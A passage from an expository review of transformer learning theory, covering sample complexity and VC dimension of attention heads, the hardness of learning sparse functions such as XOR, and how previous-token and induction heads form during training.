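For this to reach 2ᴺ, N can be at most of the order of kn log(k + 1).

In a model of width 10,000, a head's QK circuit has 100 million entries, but the head's VC dimension on strings of 100 bits is still 101. Ignoring constants, about 10,000 examples are therefore enough for an error rate of 1%.

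These bounds limit how much data is needed, but not how hard it is to find weights that fit the data. For example, thirty heads can compute the parity of 30 bits. In this case, kn log₂(k + 1) is about 4,500, while there are more than a billion 30-bit strings. A small fraction of the strings could therefore be enough to learn parity, but training would still have to find weights whose large contributions cancel almost exactly.

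*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) shows that the VC dimension of a whole transformer with ℓ layers, W trainable weights and n tokens is at most on the order of ℓW log(nW), and that some architectures come close to this limit. Width matters here because it increases W, and because the inputs can be arbitrary vectors instead of tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

Their bound applies to hard attention. A softmax can imitate the logistic function, and networks built from logistic units can have much larger VC dimensions. The single-layer bound avoids this problem because the query is fixed, so the proof can treat each exponentiated score as a free variable.

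Text length matters because a longer text gives a head more positions to attend to. A text of 1,025 tokens, for example, has room for all 1,024 patterns of ten yes-or-no answers, so a head can determine all ten by attending to one position. Yang, Srebro and Li chain such lookups across layers to show that the factor log n is necessary. They also prove nearly the same bounds for models that write out intermediate steps, provided the training examples include those steps. In these bounds, n is the combined length of the input and the steps.

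### Functions of a few tokens

Many useful functions are sparse, meaning they depend on only a few tokens in the text. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) prove in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* that a head with weights of limited size can learn such functions from a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the text's length.

The number of examples needed must grow somewhat with the length of the text. Suppose the answer is the AND of three unknown bits in a text of 300. There are about 4.5 million ways to choose the three bits, and each example provides at most one bit of information about the choice, so it takes at least 23 examples to be sure of identifying them. Doubling the length of the text raises this minimum by only about three examples.

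The proof that a logarithmic number of training examples is enough relies on the softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to one. A small change in the head's parameters can slightly change the score of every token, but because of this fixed sum, the effects do not add up over the whole text. The output changes by at most a constant times the largest change in any score, so the number of clearly different functions the head can compute grows slowly with the length of the text.

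Sparse functions, which depend on only s positions, can still be computed under the limit on weights. The head can attend equally to the s relevant positions, and a feed-forward network can compute the answer from the result. The head's weights then need to grow only with s and log n, though the feed-forward network's weights may have to grow exponentially with s.

An AND of three bits is also a linear threshold function, so the VC dimension of one head suggests a data requirement proportional to n + 1, not log n. The two results are compatible because the VC dimension covers every choice of weights and position vectors, while Edelman and colleagues limit the weights and fix the position vectors in advance. They note that training the position vectors could make the data requirement grow linearly with length. Without the limit on weights, the head's flexibility grows at least like log n,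 even at a width of 3, so the number of parameters alone does not determine how much data a head needs.

In experiments, one-layer transformers were trained to compute the AND of three input bits. The threshold for learning was the smallest training set that gave perfect accuracy on new inputs in at least 80% of trials, counting only the best of five runs in each trial. This threshold grew roughly with the logarithm of the input length and was about 70 examples for 300 bits. In sample runs at that length, models trained on 200 examples learned the function, while models trained on 50 fit every training example but did badly on new inputs. The models had about 100,000 parameters, far more than the number of examples they needed. Training was very unstable near the threshold.

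### When the search is the hard part

If the answer is the XOR of three unknown bits, the number of examples needed to identify them is still of the order of log n, but finding them is much harder. Each bit in an AND is correlated with the answer, so a learner can find the bits one at a time. With XOR and random inputs, no single bit or pair of bits is correlated with the answer, so the learner gets no signal until it has all three.

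To learn the XOR of s bits in a string of n bits, noisy gradient descent on batches of examples provably needs a number of steps that grows like nˢ. Edelman and colleagues found that transformers with feed-forward networks could learn the XOR of three bits in strings of up to 20. The loss stayed at the level of guessing for a while, then dropped suddenly. A string of 20 bits has only 1,140 possible triples, so this result does not show that transformers could learn the task on much longer strings. Edelman and colleagues left explaining the result to future work.

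Extra heads can also make the search harder. *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer* (2024) studies statistical query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data, much as noisy gradient descent does. In the worst case, the number of averages they need grows like the width raised to a power proportional to the number of heads, unless the averages are extremely accurate. This holds even when each input has only two tokens. Under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every layer with many heads. The most general conditions for efficient learning are unclear even for one head.

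Training for endpoint selection can use every possible input, which isolates the search problem. On a given graph, the lowest error rate of a one-head model is proportional to the smallest number of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. Finding this number is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly on every graph. Tesfaye and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a one-head model can reach a given error rate is NP-complete.

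Finding an approximately optimal model is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method, including gradient descent, can guarantee an error rate less than 1.3606 times the lowest possible on every graph. For example, if the lowest possible error rate is 10%, the method might return a model with an error rate of about 13.6%.

But the theorem is about the hardest graphs, and many graphs are easy. If a graph has no cycles, a simple sorting procedure finds a ranking in which every arrow points upwards, which is all that one head needs. If the graph contains every possible arrow, all rankings are equally good. Only accuracy above 75% can be hard to reach, because taking any ranking, and reversing it if fewer than half of the arrows point upwards, guarantees 75% on any graph.

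On graphs with every arrow, the best ranking is trivial to find, so NP-hardness does not explain why trained one-head models stayed below 75% on them. A second head removes the theoretical difficulty, because the same explicit construction works on every graph. The hardness result is about getting the best performance from a model that is too small for the task.

### How a previous-token head forms

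*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies how one softmax head learns to copy the previous token, the first step of the induction circuit. In the main experiment, the inputs are random strings of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of five. At each position the model must output the token before it, except at the first, where it must output the last token of the string.

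The most probable attention pattern can be calculated given P training strings and a preference for small weights. Uniform attention needs no differences between scores, so very small weights can produce it. Attending to the previous token fits the data better but needs larger weights. The better fit counts for more as the number of training strings grows, and at about 300 strings attending to the previous token becomes more probable than uniform attention.

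The best solution jumps from nearly uniform attention to copying, and the loss drops sharply. The change is abrupt because both patterns are local optima near this point, and the patterns between them are worse. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, and boiling water is an example.

For long strings of n tokens, the critical number of training strings grows like n (ln n)². Going from 25 to 50 tokens roughly triples this quantity. The critical number also depends on the strength of the preference for small weights, so the value of 300 is specific to this set-up.

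Lavie and colleagues checked the theory by training networks with Adam, a standard training method, ten for each of 14 training-set sizes between 1 and 800 strings. The jump again occurred at about 300 strings, and every softmax network reached the best solution, so gradient-based search does not seem to be an obstacle on this task. A head can represent the copying pattern regardless of how many strings it is trained on, but fewer than about 300 strings are not enough to justify the larger weights.

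They compared this with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and uses the scores directly as weights. The change was then much more gradual. The attention layer contributed nothing with very few strings and attended equally to all tokens with about 100. The copying pattern began to appear at around 300 strings and was sharp by 800. At this stage, the team discarded the Adam runs that got stuck in worse solutions.

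Lavie and colleagues argue that the jump under softmax gives no advance warning, so it would be hard to predict when a model will start to copy. But each point on their curve is a separate network trained to completion, so the jump occurs as the amount of data increases, not at a particular moment in training. Someone watching a single run might still see signs of progress. The head also receives the correct answer at every position, whereas a previous-token head in a language model learns only from its effect on later predictions.

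### How long an induction circuit takes

*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) analyses how learning develops over time in a two-layer model. The model has to produce two numbers. One is the token two places before the last, which the model can find by position alone. The other is the output of an induction head, which requires the model to compare tokens.

They prove that learning goes through four phases. The model first learns most of the positional part, while at least 99% of the initial error on the induction part remains. The induction part then stays on a plateau, improves suddenly and finally converges. The length of the plateau is proportional to

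(1 + α)² n log(1/σ) / w²

Here n is the length of the text, α is the weight of the positional part relative to the induction part, σ is the initial size of the model's weights, and w determines how strongly the target induction head favours matching tokens. The model therefore learns the induction head later when the text is longer or the positional part has more weight.

The logarithm arises because the matching score contains the product of a query weight and a key weight, and each grows at a rate proportional to the other. If both start close to zero, they grow exponentially but remain too small to matter for a long time. Reducing the initial weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles log(1/σ), and so doubles the length of the plateau. The weight that controls attention by position instead grows at a steady rate from the start.

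The loss hardly changes during the plateau, but the matching weights keep growing. In this model, a researcher who measured the weights could see the induction head developing before it affected the predictions.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, train both layers together. Their model reads pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. With vectors of D numbers, the model has 28D² weights. Muşat and colleagues prove that if the weights start at zero, training can move them in only 19 independent directions, whatever D is. For D = 64, all 114,688 weights therefore depend on 19 numbers.

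In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it and copy it, another matches the repeated item with that copy, and the third sends the label to the output. When the researchers held the other 16 numbers at zero, the induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly faster. They analysed the three numbers alone and proved that they always grow in the same order. The output number has to grow first, because the attention patterns cannot affect the loss while it is zero. The time until the induction head forms grows with the square of the context length.

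All three analyses make strong simplifications, and none includes a feed-forward network.

| | Lavie and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Muşat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | one layer, one head | two layers, three heads | two layers, two heads |
| Inputs | random tokens | one random number per token | pairs of random vectors |
| Numbers that describe the model | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Training data | limited | unlimited | unlimited |
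| Order of training | not modelled | first layer, then second | both layers together |
| Initial weights | not modelled | small and equal | zero |

Doubling the length of the text doubles the plateau in Wang and colleagues' analysis and quadruples the total time in the other. These results don't conflict, because Wang and colleagues finish training the first layer before starting the second, so their plateau excludes the time it takes to learn the previous-token head. The two analyses also use different tasks.

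Plateaus also appear when several softmax heads learn together. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) analyses a task in which some past positions matter more than others, and finds that heads specialise in stages. Earlier research on similar tasks showed that the gradient is close to zero at solutions that use only some of the relevant tokens. Training can therefore stay near such a solution for a long time before it improves.

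When a model can represent several solutions, chance may decide which one it learns. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer model with one head per layer in which three induction circuits compete. In 12 training runs that differed only in random seed, the model did not always learn the same circuit.

### Induction heads in language-model training

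In the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The loss curve had a small bump at the same time.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracks three open models with about one billion parameters each. Their induction circuits grew to three to six heads within the first 6 to 25 billion training tokens, then stayed the same size or shrank slightly over the remaining 300 billion to 5 trillion. But the heads in each circuit kept changing, so studying one checkpoint may not identify the heads that perform induction later.

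Token counts from different models are hard to compare. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that a simple equation using only batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form. A larger model has more room for an induction circuit, but model size did not affect when the circuit formed.

The sudden appearance of induction heads does not seem to depend on special training examples at that moment. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributed to an induction head. The head's induction score rose sharply in a short period, but the influential examples were spread evenly over training. Influential examples from earlier or later in training also worked better than random ones when inserted into that period. The head still developed when 95% of the examples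 in that period were masked. These results fit the two-layer analysis with a plateau, in which growth is slow and becomes visible only late.

### Solutions that training misses

An induction head is of little use on some training data. If "Ada" rarely appears twice in a text, or if a different surname follows it each time, looking up the earlier occurrence hardly improves the predictions. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably the first token predicts the second. Induction heads formed on only one side of an approximate boundary defined by these two quantities, although a two-layer model can represent the circuit on both sides.

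More data can help when more than one function fits the training examples. Many functions fit the 50 examples of a three-bit AND, and the models had found one of them. Larger training sets ruled out the wrong ones. The one-head models for endpoint selection were already trained on every possible input, so more data could not have brought them closer to 75%.

Training data can also favour a shortcut over a general method, much as ordinary text seems to make language models better at copying forwards than backwards. Rajaraman and colleagues cite a result on graphs by Ye, Fu, Jia and Sharan. A simplified transformer with ℓ layers can determine whether two points are connected in any graph whose diameter, the longest distance between connected points, is at most 3^ℓ, or 81 steps with four layers. Whether gradient descent finds this method depends on the training graphs, and on some distributions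 the model instead learns to predict the answer from the number of connections each point has. More graphs from the same distribution would not necessarily correct this, because the shortcut would work on most of them too.
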